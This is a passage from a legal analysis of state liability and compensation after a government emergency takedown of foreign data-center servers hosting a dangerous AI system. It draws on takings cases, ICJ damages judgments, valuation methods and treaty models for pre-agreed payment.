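State immunity does not protect A in its own courts, but other rules may. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan with cruise missiles, claiming that it was linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden's network. The owners denied this and sued for $50 million under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed the case. It held that the Constitution let the President decide whether to treat the plant as an enemy target, and that courts could not review his decision.

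The operator would have a better claim if A accepted that the operator was innocent, because a court could then decide whether A must pay without reviewing the intelligence behind the takedown. But if A insisted that the servers were a military threat, or that the operator was helping the AI system, a court following *El-Shifa* would probably refuse to decide the case.

A foreign owner may be unable to sue the United States for compensation. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a woman from Uzbekistan said that local authorities had demolished her cafeteria beside the American embassy in Tashkent at the embassy's request. The Federal Circuit rejected her claim because she had no substantial voluntary connection with the United States. An operator with American offices or customers might satisfy that test more easily.

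Recent American cases on domestic emergencies are also mixed. In *TrinCo v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had burned a company's trees to stop wildfires from spreading. The Federal Circuit allowed the case to continue and held that the government escapes payment only if there was an actual emergency, the danger was imminent and the response was necessary. This test resembles Article 25 and would help an operator that could show that disconnecting the servers would have been enough.

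Police in Texas wrecked Vicki Baker's house while pursuing an armed fugitive hiding there, and a jury awarded her almost $60,000. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected her claim under the federal Constitution because the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2024, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the underlying question was important and that the Court had never decided it. An operator can therefore still argue that the Constitution requires payment, but it is unlikely to win in the lower courts.

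British law contains a more generous precedent. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the government had acted lawfully but had to compensate the company. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act, which abolished the right to compensation for this kind of destruction, even for past cases.

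The Act covers destruction during a war or in contemplation of one. If Britain took down servers abroad in peacetime, the operator could argue that the original rule still applies. This would be a bold claim, since Burmah Oil was a British company with property in a British colony, and the courts sometimes refuse to hear claims about government action abroad. The operator could still cite the Burmah Oil decision to show that a government can act lawfully in an emergency and have to pay compensation.

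### What emergency-shutdown laws provide

Lawmakers could avoid some of this uncertainty by including compensation in the laws that let a government stop an AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume, so governments have probably not settled who pays for the downtime either.

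He also describes how a stop can affect far more people than the government intended. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, not a takedown, but it left many customers in the same position as the customers of the 1,500 idle servers.

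Perez wants governments to have emergency authority to order shutdowns at the infrastructure level, which could include data centers. A government that adopts this proposal will need a rule on compensation, and older laws offer models. An American communications statute lets the President take control of or close communications facilities in certain wars and emergencies, and requires just compensation for their "use or control". An owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75% of it immediately and can sue for more. It is unclear whether merely closing a facility counts as "control" under the statute, so a new law for data centers should mention closure expressly.

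German police laws are broader and generally give appropriate compensation to people who were not responsible for a danger but suffered loss because the police had to act against them. As under the Civil Code, the owners of neighbouring servers would have a stronger claim than the operator of a server that hosted the AI system, because police law can hold owners responsible for the condition of their property.

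National laws of this kind normally cover what a government does at home, so they would seldom help an operator in B against A. They could help if B itself shut down the data center after a warning from A. The operator could then claim compensation from its own government under a law written for that purpose, without dealing with state immunity or the plea of necessity. Such a law would give the operator a financial reason to cooperate with B early.

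## Valuing hardware, data and downtime

In the invented case, A could owe $5 million or $149 million for the same takedown. Most of the difference depends on whether the law requires A to pay for losses that its plea of necessity excuses. Even if A and B agree on the law, they still have to value the burnt-out machines, missing files and idle days. Article 27(b) provides no valuation method, so they will probably use the methods that tribunals apply to wrongful acts.

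A sensible valuation goes in this order:

1. Establish what each claimant lost.
2. Show that the takedown caused the loss.
3. Choose a measure, such as the market price of a server.
4. Deduct what the claimant could reasonably have avoided.
5. Remove anything counted twice.
6. Consider interest.

Interest comes last because it should run only on the amount that survives the other steps.

### Proving the loss and its cause

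The most useful example is the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018). Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected wetland in Costa Rica, clearing 6.19 hectares and removing nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million plus interest, while Nicaragua thought it owed no more than $188,504. The court awarded $378,890.59, including interest. Nicaragua paid in full about five weeks later, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organizations.

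For each item, the court asked whether Costa Rica had proved the loss, whether there was a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" with Nicaragua's wrongful conduct, and how much was due. It allowed the cost of a helicopter used to build a dyke across one channel, but not $6,183 for a flight the previous year that had not gone near the site. It rejected a $3,706.41 bill for boarding that Costa Rica had not explained, and corrected a multiplication error in the fuel costs. It also refused compensation for equipping two new police stations, because the stations' purpose was not to monitor Nicaragua's activities.

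The operator should therefore keep separate invoices for work the takedown made necessary, and should not expect A to pay for a general security upgrade. The court refused to award compensation for officials' ordinary working time, as in the *Saiga* case, so C's health agency has a better chance of recovering overtime and contractors' fees than regular wages.

A claimant normally has to prove its own loss, but the court accepted that this rule can be relaxed when the other side is better placed to establish the facts. This could help B a great deal if A seized the servers' logs or holds the only surviving copy of a disk, because a tribunal could reasonably expect A to produce that evidence.

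Other tribunals describe the causal link differently. Oyarzábal noted in July 2026 that investment tribunals have variously required foreseeability, proximate cause or a sufficient causal link. He also cited the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which concluded in 2007 that the choice of words often makes no difference to the result. The wording probably makes no difference for a server that A burned out, but it could matter more for a customer that lost a contract three months later.

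### When the evidence is thin

The ICJ's other recent judgment of this kind, *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2022), concerned a much larger loss that was less well documented. The Congo claimed more than $11 billion for Uganda's part in the war of 1998 to 2003. The court awarded $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for looted natural resources. These were global sums, meaning the court set one amount for each category of loss without pricing each death or building. It aimed for a figure within the range the evidence allowed and considered what was equitable.

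A global sum would suit a takedown in which thousands of small customers lost files and few can prove what the files were worth. It is less suitable for 500 servers with serial numbers and purchase records, because a tribunal would ask why the owners hadn't produced the records. B also shouldn't treat a global sum as an easy way to avoid proving its losses, since the Congo received about 3% of what it had claimed.

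The Congo also claimed compensation for damage to its economy as a whole, but the court found no sufficient causal link between that damage and Uganda's conduct. As the International Law Commission noted in 2024, the court did not decide whether such damage is ever compensable. A claim by B that the outage had slowed its economic growth would probably also fail for lack of a sufficient causal link.

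### What a ruined server is worth

Market value is the price a willing, well-informed buyer would have paid for the server just before the takedown. Replacement cost is the price of obtaining an equivalent machine. Book value is the figure in the owner's accounts, usually the purchase price minus a deduction for each year of age.

The United Nations' 2001 commentary on Article 36 treats market value as the usual measure of compensation for property destroyed by a wrongful act. This measure is easy to apply when similar goods are freely traded. But operators often sell used AI servers in bulk under private contracts, so A and B may have to rely on quotes from several dealers.

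When nobody is selling a comparable machine, replacement cost is the natural alternative to market value. The ICJ used it in *Corfu Channel* for the destroyer *Saumarez*, which the mines had damaged beyond repair, and accepted Britain's figure of £700,087. For servers, this measure is generous to the owners if the only available replacements are new. Suppose the 500 servers in the invented case cost $300,000 each two years ago, and new ones still cost that much. Replacing them would cost $150 million, but the owners would get machines with two more years of life than the ones they lost. A could fairly ask for a deduction, which might bring the figure close to the lost servers' market value of $100 million.

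Book value has the advantage that someone recorded it before the dispute and for another purpose. Its weakness is that it depends on how long the owner expected the server to last. If the owner spreads the $300,000 cost evenly over the server's life, the book value after two years is:

| Expected life | Value of one server | Value of 500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $200,000 | $100 million |
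| Five years | $180,000 | $90 million |
| Three years | $100,000 | $50 million |

Companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate from five years to five and a half. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic for AI hardware.

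Judging by rental prices, AI hardware appears to lose value quickly, at least for a while. By most accounts, the hourly rental price of Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after AI chip of 2023, fell by more than half over the following two years. But scarcity can keep old machines valuable, and a sharp rise in memory prices from late 2025 made new servers more expensive. Because no single depreciation rate is reliable, A and B should look for sale and rental prices of the same model from the weeks before the takedown, and use book value only as a check.

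The valuation date matters more than usual for servers because they lose value so quickly. If prices fall by 30% a year, servers worth $100 million on the day of the takedown would be worth $49 million two years later. The court in *Factory at Chorzów* valued a factory at the date of compensation, which let the owner benefit from any increase in value. B should rely instead on *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ used the cost at the time of the loss, because a later date would let A save money by delaying payment.

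### What lost data is worth

The loss to a customer with a good backup is the cost of restoring the files and checking that the AI system isn't hidden among them. Without a backup, the customer may be able to re-create the files from emails, paper records or the original measurements, usually at a much higher cost, though some data can't be re-created.

A fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 caused hardware loss, data loss and downtime. It started in backup batteries and took 709 government systems offline. The fire destroyed 96 of them, and officials shut down most of the others as a precaution or because they had lost power and cooling. Some systems were still offline more than a month later.

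The worst data loss was on G-Drive, a storage service where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy elsewhere. The ministry responsible for government personnel suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all their work there. Officials could recover many final reports from a separate document system and re-create some other files from emails and copies on individual computers, but they lost the drafts and notes that existed only on G-Drive.

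A valuer should therefore ask which files have no other copy before putting a price on 858 terabytes, or on any other volume of data. Volume is a poor measure of the loss, since a few megabytes of vaccination records may matter far more than a terabyte of security camera footage.

The Daejeon fire also made it hard to count the affected systems. Officials first counted 647 and raised the figure to 709 about two weeks later, after recovering the software that kept track of them. If the operator's inventory was on the servers that A took down, B's first list of losses will probably be incomplete too, so B shouldn't sign a final settlement based on it.

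The wetland case provides some guidance on valuing data that nobody can rebuild. Costa Rica valued the lost benefits of the wetland, such as timber, clean air and wildlife habitat, at about $2.8 million over 50 years. Nicaragua proposed a total of less than $35,000, based on the $309 per hectare per year that Costa Rica paid landowners to protect similar habitat. The International Court of Justice accepted neither method. It started from Nicaragua's alternative calculation of $84,296, found that this undervalued several benefits, and awarded $120,000 for the wetland as a whole.

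The court rejected the $309 because a payment that persuades a landowner to leave trees standing does not measure what the trees are worth. Cloud customers could use the same reasoning, since the monthly fee for storing a file doesn't measure the file's value. But the court did not explain how it got from $84,296 to its own figure of $120,000. A tribunal might value the health agency's lost records with as little explanation, which would leave the agency little basis for predicting the result.

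The court also refused to pay for new soil to fill the channels because they had already refilled naturally. Likewise, a customer shouldn't recover the cost of re-creating files that it has since found elsewhere.

In the invented case, customers would have to spend $15 million re-creating their data, but ordinary backups would have saved them $6 million of that. The remaining $9 million is for data that even a careful customer would have had to re-create.

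### Whether lost income is a material loss

The method for valuing downtime after a wrongful takedown is fairly settled. The claimant takes the income it would probably have earned and subtracts the costs it saved, such as electricity for the idle machines. An umpire did something similar in 1875 for the *Montijo*, an American ship seized in Panama, allowing a fixed sum for each day its owners could not use it. The loss does not have to involve property damage. A panel of the UN Compensation Commission accepted claims for a decline in business from companies that had kept operating with their property intact.

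Tribunals prefer to base these calculations on past earnings rather than forecasts. In 1990, a tribunal hearing a claim against Sri Lanka awarded nothing for lost profits because the business was new and had no record of earnings. A newly opened data center could face the same problem.

All of these claims involved wrongful acts. If A's plea succeeds, B can ask only for "material loss" under Article 27(b), and the commentary does not settle whether that includes lost income.

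A can point out that Article 36 expressly covers lost profits and Article 27(b) does not. The French and Spanish versions of Article 27(b) also help A, because they refer to actual loss (*perte effective* and *pérdida efectiva*), which seems to describe a burnt-out server better than income the operator never received. If the Commission meant to cover everything in Article 36, it is hard to see why it chose a narrower term.

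B can reply that "material" simply means the opposite of "moral", since Article 31 refers to damage "whether material or moral". On that reading, Article 27(b) excludes the affront to B's sovereignty but covers any financial loss. The wetland case gives B some support, because the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to compensate for "material damages" and then awarded money for benefits that the wetland couldn't provide while it recovered. Those lost benefits are quite similar to the income lost while a server is idle.

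B seems to have the better argument about income from contracts that already existed when the takedown began. The operator was entitled to that money and didn't receive it, so it is reasonable to call this an actual loss. Profits from customers the operator hoped to attract are much harder to describe that way. No court seems to have decided the point, and A and B would do better to specify which income they mean than to argue about the word "material".

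### Avoidable losses and double counting

Claimants can recover what they reasonably spend to limit their losses, even if some of it turns out to be unnecessary. Costa Rica bought more construction material than it needed for the dyke, and Nicaragua objected to paying for the surplus. The court allowed the cost because the site was hard to reach and it made sense to bring enough at the start. An operator that has to replace 1,500 machines quickly and rents 1,600 should be able to recover the whole bill, but not if it rents 5,000.

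The $6 million that backups would have saved is a slightly different problem, because the customers' mistake came before the takedown. If the takedown was wrongful, this is a question of contribution to the injury, and a tribunal has to consider how careless each customer was. It might deduct less than the full $6 million, especially from a small firm that thought its provider made the backups. For simplicity, this calculation deducts all of it. A and B could do the same in a voluntary settlement.

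Some losses can appear twice in different forms. If the operator refunds a customer's fees, only the operator has lost that money, so only the operator should claim it.

Lost income from the ruined servers is harder to value. The market value of a server already reflects the income that buyers expect it to earn. If A pays the full market value plus the income the server would have earned afterwards, it pays for some of that income twice. But the operator may be without a machine for months while waiting for a replacement. Analysts at UBS estimated that the wait for H100 chips fell from between eight and eleven months in late 2023 to three or four months in early 2024.

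If the 500 ruined servers earned as much as the others, a 90-day wait for replacements would cost the operator about $15 million in income. Its true loss is smaller because a replacement that arrives 90 days late will also remain useful for longer. The operator would have a good claim for part of the $15 million if it proved that it lost customers during the wait, or for the cost of renting other machines. The totals below leave this item out.

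### The sums in the invented case

All of these figures are illustrative. They assume that:

- the 500 ruined servers had a market value of $100 million;
- re-creating the data costs $15 million, of which backups would have saved $6 million;
- the 1,500 intact servers earned $0.5 million a day after costs;
- the customers proved a further $25 million of losses, all of which arose in the first 20 days.

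They also assume that A owes the customers' $25 million only if it owes full reparation for the whole takedown.

| Loss, in millions of dollars | No duty to pay for lawful action | Duty covers property and data | Duty also covers lost income | Plea fails and A owes full reparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined servers | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Data, after deducting $6 million | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
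| Income, days 1 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Income, days 21 to 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Customers' further losses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total before interest | 5 | 114 | 124 | 149 |

The $5 million appears in every column because A had no excuse for keeping the servers offline after day 20. That amount could change if a tribunal dated the end of the danger differently. If A could not have known before the end of day 23 that the AI system was gone, A would owe for seven days, or $3.5 million. If inspectors had cleared 1,200 of the servers by the end of day 10 and A kept them offline anyway, A would owe about $9 million.

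Property and data add $109 million, by far the largest step. Scholars and governments disagree about whether A must pay this after a successful plea. Lost income during the danger adds only $10 million, so whether income counts as a material loss matters much less here than the value of the servers. That value could fall by $50 million if A persuaded a tribunal to assume a three-year life. The income question would matter more than server value in a takedown that idled many servers and ruined few.

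The last column adds the customers' losses, such as sales they missed while their websites were down. Their contracts would normally prevent them from recovering most of this money from the operator, but those limits do not apply to a claim between states. They would still have to prove that the takedown caused the losses. If some of the $25 million had arisen after day 20, A would owe that part in every column.

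B cannot claim the whole of any of the larger totals, because a firm from C owned $24 million worth of the ruined servers and a firm from A owned $16 million worth. If no state can claim for the firm from A, governments could recover at most $133 million after a failed plea, and less if that firm also suffered some of the other losses.

### Adding interest

The International Court of Justice added no interest to Costa Rica's compensation for the wetland, because that figure already took account of the time before recovery. It did add interest of 4% a year to Costa Rica's expenses, for a total of $20,150.04 in interest. This ran from the court's 2015 judgment on responsibility, the date Costa Rica had requested. The court also set a 6% rate for any late payment after the 2018 judgment.

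In the invented case, simple interest at 4% on $149 million would add $29.8 million over five years. Compound interest, which also charges interest on earlier interest, would add $32.3 million. The difference grows with time, and after 22 years simple interest would come to about $131 million and compound interest to about $204 million.

Interest can add a lot to compensation when a tribunal rules decades after the property was taken. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the tribunal awarded about $16 million, including interest, for land it valued at $4.15 million when Costa Rica took it 22 years earlier. In *Total v. Argentina* (2013), the tribunal chose a lower interest rate to keep the interest in proportion, since it would otherwise have nearly doubled the compensation.

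Article 38 covers interest only on sums owed for wrongful acts. If A's plea succeeds, B can rely on Article 38 for the $5 million but not for the other $109 million or $119 million. B should therefore ask for a payment date and an interest rate for late payment in any settlement.

### The dispute in the International Law Commission

The International Law Commission's new project on compensation has reopened several of these questions. The broadest disagreement is about whether one set of rules can serve every kind of case. Paparinskis assumed in a 2024 outline for the Commission that the consequences of a wrongful act generally don't depend on which obligation the state breached. Oyarzábal thinks they do depend on it, and that a general rule covering investment, human rights and environmental claims would have little practical use.

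The use of discounted cash flow is disputed. The method adds up the income an asset should earn in the future, reducing each year's amount to allow for delay and risk. Investment tribunals often use it to value businesses, but the 2001 commentary was cautious about it because small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result.

AI servers illustrate that danger. Suppose each ruined server would have earned $100,000 a year for three more years. At a 10% discount rate, the 500 servers would be worth about $124 million. If earnings instead fell by 30% a year as newer chips arrived, the total would be about $93 million. Both forecasts are plausible, so each side would find an expert to support the one it preferred.

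Oyarzábal and two other members, Mangklatanakul and Grossman, do not want the Commission to present discounted cash flow as the general method. Oyarzábal argues that it measures what an asset is worth, not the injury its owner suffered, and that it can count future profits twice. He would prefer the Commission to set out general valuation principles and let the choice of method depend on the circumstances. That approach seems right for servers, because people buy, sell and rent them, so valuing them usually doesn't require a forecast of their income.

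In *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, Shao criticizes market-based valuation in investment cases more broadly, arguing that it reduces property to its price and ignores the public purposes that national law recognizes. The health agency's records, for example, might have a market price close to zero because nobody could lawfully buy them, even though patients depend on them. Shao wants states to negotiate different rules for different kinds of claims and suggests using general principles of law until they do.

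Oyarzábal also questions whether compound interest belongs in claims between states. The 2001 commentary accepted it only in special circumstances. Practice since then has been divided. According to the 2024 outline, tribunals have awarded it in law of the sea disputes, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has rejected it, and nobody has asked the ICJ for it. B can therefore request compound interest but should not count on receiving it.

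The proposed safeguard against crippling compensation could affect the largest claims. In 2001 the International Law Commission thought it had dealt with the problem by limiting compensation to losses that a state had actually caused and that were not too remote. This limit does not help a poor state that did cause an enormous loss. In the Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ left open whether a court should consider what the responsible state can afford.

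Most states able to take down a foreign data center could afford $149 million. But if A ruined 50,000 servers at the same price per server, the hardware alone would cost $10 billion. Supporters of a safeguard worry that such a bill would deter governments from protecting the public. The argument against a safeguard is that the operator and its customers would have to bear whatever A did not pay, and they may be no better able to afford it.

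Allowing payment over time would be a fairer first step than reducing the total. The ICJ allowed Uganda to pay its $325 million in five yearly instalments. The International Law Commission has not yet published anything on the topic from its Drafting Committee, so a tribunal hearing a claim now would have to work from the 2001 commentary and the cases.

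## Agreeing on compensation before an emergency

A and B could avoid much of this argument by agreeing, before any emergency, what A will pay if it disables servers in B. Without an agreement, A could owe anything from $5 million to $149 million in the invented case. Governments are free to agree on an amount or a formula, and states already have comparable arrangements for boarding ships, stationing troops and launching satellites. Several of these require the acting state to pay only if it was mistaken or went too far, so A and B would have to adapt them to cover a justified takedown.

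### What two states can settle between themselves

For a lawful takedown, a treaty would fill the gap that Article 27(b) leaves, by giving B a rule that requires A to pay.

For an unlawful takedown, the general rules already require full reparation, so an agreement between A and B on compensation would replace those rules. Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows this, because the Articles do not apply where special rules of international law govern the same matter. A treaty could even prevent A from relying on necessity, and a cautious host state might ask for that.

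The agreement should state whether its rates are the most B can claim, and for which kinds of takedown. Suppose A and B agree on 80% of the value of each ruined server but don't specify whether B can claim more. If A's plea later fails, B could ask a tribunal for the other 20%. A special rule doesn't displace a general one just because both deal with the same subject. The International Law Commission explained that the two must actually conflict, or the parties must have intended one to exclude the other. It gave the example of *Neumeister v. Austria* (1974), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights' specific provision on compensation for unlawful detention did not prevail over its more general provision on compensation.

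Some governments may want to keep such an agreement secret and so not register it with the UN. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, a state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the ICJ. A and B would need to name an arbitral tribunal instead.

### Permission to act and a promise to pay

If B agrees in advance that A may disable servers in an emergency, A can rely on consent and doesn't have to meet the conditions for necessity in Article 25. If B agrees only on what A will pay, A still has to meet them. A could then pay in full and on time and still be in breach if a call to B's government would have been enough to deal with the emergency.

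B's agreement to a price should not count as permission for a takedown, because the Commission wrote that a state must actually express its consent and that nobody can presume it. A might still argue otherwise, but a sentence in the agreement stating that the payment terms don't authorize a takedown would remove the doubt.

When B gives permission, it can require A to pay compensation, but breaking a condition doesn't always cancel consent. The Commission used the example of foreign troops whose government fails to pay rent for their base. The failure is wrongful, but it doesn't turn the troops into an occupying army. Similarly, if A disables servers with B's permission and then refuses to pay, A breaches its promise but the takedown probably stays lawful. B would be better protected if its permission took effect only after A had deposited the money.

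Ship-boarding treaties show how states can give permission quickly. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) covers ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. American officers ask the Marshall Islands government before boarding one of its ships in international waters. If the government acknowledges the request but doesn't answer within four hours, they may board and search the ship but not detain it. A and B could adopt a similar rule under which silence lets A isolate a data center from the network but not destroy anything in it.

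A multilateral treaty on terrorism and weapons smuggling at sea, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), gives states more choice. A state normally has to authorize each boarding expressly, but it can also accept the four-hour rule in advance or authorize boardings in general. It can withdraw either declaration at any time. This makes advance permission easier to give, but A can't be sure the permission will still be in force when an emergency comes.

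A state can also limit what it gives up by granting permission. Verdragenbank's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records a Danish declaration about these boardings. When Denmark authorizes one, it agrees only not to complain that the boarding infringed its sovereignty. B could copy this wording so that its permission doesn't affect the owners' claims for ruined servers.

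A fast channel between the governments would also change how the law on necessity applies in practice. If B has an office that answers within four hours, A will find it hard to show that a takedown was the only way to deal with the emergency, unless A called that office first or could not wait for an answer.

### States outside the agreement

A and B can't settle C's claims without C. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, 1972), a treaty can't impose obligations on a state that is not a party to it unless that state accepts them. B's permission also excuses A only from its obligations to B. If A owes C a duty to protect the data of C's health agency, C can ignore the rates A and B agreed on and claim its full loss.

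But A and B can offer C compensation through their agreement. Under Article 36 of the Convention, a treaty can give a right to an outside state if the parties intend this and that state agrees. The agreement could let any state whose public data was on the servers claim compensation at the agreed rates if it gives up its other claims over the takedown. C might well accept, because it will often struggle to show that A owed it anything.

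### Treaties that pay for mistakes or excess

The closest model is the Intervention Convention, a 1969 treaty prompted by the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. Its text is in Tractatenblad's *International Convention relating to intervention on the high seas* (1970). The treaty lets a coastal state take necessary measures on the high seas against a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution from a damaged ship. The measures must be proportionate and must end as soon as they have worked. Proportionality depends on how likely and how serious the pollution is, whether the measures are likely to work, and how much damage they may do.

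Under Article VI, the coastal state pays only for damage from measures that went beyond what was reasonably necessary. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, gives the same account in *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. If A and B adopted this rule, A would owe $5 million for keeping the servers offline after day 20, but nothing for the 500 ruined machines if ruining them was reasonably necessary. A would like this rule because it settles the open question in Article 27(b) in A's favour.

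B would prefer the Convention's rules on disputes, which let either state require conciliation and, if that fails, arbitration. The state that took the measures can't refuse just because the owners haven't yet sued in its own courts. B could ask for this procedure even if it rejects the rule on payment.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes payment depend on whether the acting state's suspicions were right. A warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects piracy, slave trading or a few other things. Article 110(3) requires compensation for any loss if the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them. The text doesn't specify who pays, but it is presumably the warship's state. A lawful boarding can therefore still lead to payment. In the invented case, however, the AI system was on the servers, so A would owe nothing under this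 rule.

Under the 2005 protocol, states are liable if the grounds for their measures prove unfounded, or if the measures were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonable "in light of available information". The flag state doesn't become liable merely by authorizing the boarding. This division of risk would suit a takedown fairly well. A would bear the risk of being wrong about whether an AI system was there, while a tribunal would judge A's methods on what A knew at the time.

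In ICS, ISF and ICFTU's *Comments on draft article 8bis (8)(b)* (2004), two shipping associations and a trade union confederation objected that the protocol's draft covered only losses from detaining or delaying a ship. They asked for compensation for all damage, and for private people to be able to bring claims against states. The final text covers "any damage, harm or loss" and requires states to provide "effective recourse", but it doesn't explicitly grant a private right to sue.

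They also pointed out that ships cannot commit acts. The final text still denies compensation, even when the grounds for the measures prove unfounded, if "the ship" did something that justified the measures. The same loose wording would cause more trouble in a data center, where the operator, a customer or the AI system might have acted suspiciously. A and B should specify whose conduct counts. Otherwise A could refuse to pay an innocent operator because of what the AI system did on its machines.

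The bilateral boarding agreements provide weaker guarantees. Under the Marshall Islands agreement, the domestic law of the state that carried out the operation governs most claims for damage. The two governments must consult about compensation if that state's officers broke the agreement or acted unreasonably. The *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) also requires consultation over action taken on "unfounded suspicions", and an allegation is enough to start consultations. Neither agreement fixes an amount or guarantees arbitration, so a similar duty to consult would do little to make payment to B more reliable.

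The Cyprus agreement does contain one clause worth copying. After either state ends the agreement, it continues to apply for 12 months to earlier acts that haven't yet led to proceedings. Without a similar clause, A might try to escape payment by ending its agreement with B shortly after a takedown.

### Treaties that can cover lawful action

The NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, which governs troops that one member stations in another, has a useful system for sharing costs. If visiting troops damage private property while on duty, Article VIII lets the host government settle the claim under its own law, as if its own troops had done the damage. The host then recovers part of the money, which is 75% when one visiting force is solely responsible.

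Whether this arrangement covers lawful action depends on the host's law. If B's law would compensate innocent owners for an emergency takedown by B's own forces, B would pay $100 million for the ruined servers and recover $75 million from A. The owners would deal only with B and wouldn't have to overcome A's immunity. Because B would pay a quarter of each claim, it would have a reason to reject inflated ones. B would bear $25 million of the loss although it did nothing wrong, but it might accept this in return for controlling the process, especially if the takedown protected B too.

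The 1972 Space Liability Convention is more generous to victims. A state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the launch was lawful and nobody was careless. The victim's state can claim without first exhausting local remedies, and if it doesn't claim, the state where the damage happened can. Under a similar rule, B could claim for the 120 ruined servers that belonged to the firm from C if C didn't. The Convention doesn't cover a launching state's own nationals, so such a rule wouldn't help the firm from A that lost 80 servers.

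The analogy is imperfect because a launching state pays for a danger it created, whereas A may have had no part in creating the AI system. The closest equivalent to a launching state is probably the state where the developer built the system. A and B can still borrow the idea of liability without fault, but they need a different reason for placing it on A, such as A's choice to protect itself at the owners' expense.

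The Convention's best-known case shows that a clear duty to pay doesn't guarantee full payment. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed about C$6 million, leaving out costs it would have paid anyway, such as regular salaries. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

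Canada therefore received about half of its claim after three years. The Convention defines damage in terms of injury and harm to property, and it was debatable whether that included the cost of searching for debris. A and B could have the same dispute over the cost of checking 1,500 servers for hidden copies of an AI system, unless they list inspection costs in the agreement.

| Model | What triggers payment | Who pays | Does it cover lawful action? |
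|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Convention | Damage beyond what was reasonably necessary | Coastal state that acted | No |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 110(3) | Unfounded suspicions about an innocent ship | Presumably the warship's state | Yes, if the suspicion was reasonable but wrong |
| 2005 protocol | Unfounded grounds, or unlawful or excessive measures | State responsible for the measures | Yes, if the grounds prove unfounded |
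| Boarding agreements with the Marshall Islands and Cyprus | Domestic law for most claims; consultation after alleged misconduct | Depends on that law or the consultations | Not expressly |
| NATO Status of Forces Agreement | Damage for which the host's law would make its own forces pay | Usually 75% visiting state, 25% host | Only if the host's law does |
| Space Liability Convention | Damage on the ground from a space object | Launching state | Yes |

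### A pooled fund

Instead of relying on A, states could pay the owners from a common fund. The best model is the international system for oil spills from tankers. The shipowner pays first, without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. If that isn't enough, a fund set up under a 1992 treaty pays additional compensation. Companies and other bodies in member states contribute to the fund if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea.

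This system's definition of pollution damage is a closer parallel to a takedown than anything in the boarding treaties. It includes the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or reduce pollution, and any further damage those measures cause. If a coast guard reasonably ruins a fishing pier to stop an oil slick, the pier's owner can claim compensation even though the coast guard did nothing wrong. A fund for AI emergencies could likewise count damage from a lawful takedown as part of the damage caused by the danger itself.

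States would have to decide who pays into the fund. It could charge companies that train the most powerful AI systems or run the largest data centers, much as oil spill funds charge companies that receive oil. Charging 1,000 data centers $100,000 each per year would raise $100 million a year, roughly the value of the ruined servers in the invented case.

A fund has two main advantages over payment by A. The money is available even if A is poor or denies that it did anything, and A doesn't bear the whole cost of a takedown that protects many states. The main disadvantage is that A has less reason to be careful if others pay. The fund could deal with this by making A pay part of each claim, perhaps the first 20%, and by recovering everything from A if the takedown was unlawful.

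The oil system also shows that a fund can be too small to pay claims in full. The 1992 fund can raise total compensation for one spill to about 203 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or a little under $300 million. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the limit was lower, and the fund at first paid only 15% of each proven loss because it expected claims to far exceed that limit. States later created an optional supplementary fund. An AI fund would probably face the same problem if a takedown hit one of the largest data centers.

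Membership could be a bigger obstacle. The oil system works without the United States, which stayed out of the 1992 fund and has its own. But an AI fund without the United States or China would lack many of the most important contributors and two of the states most able to carry out a takedown.

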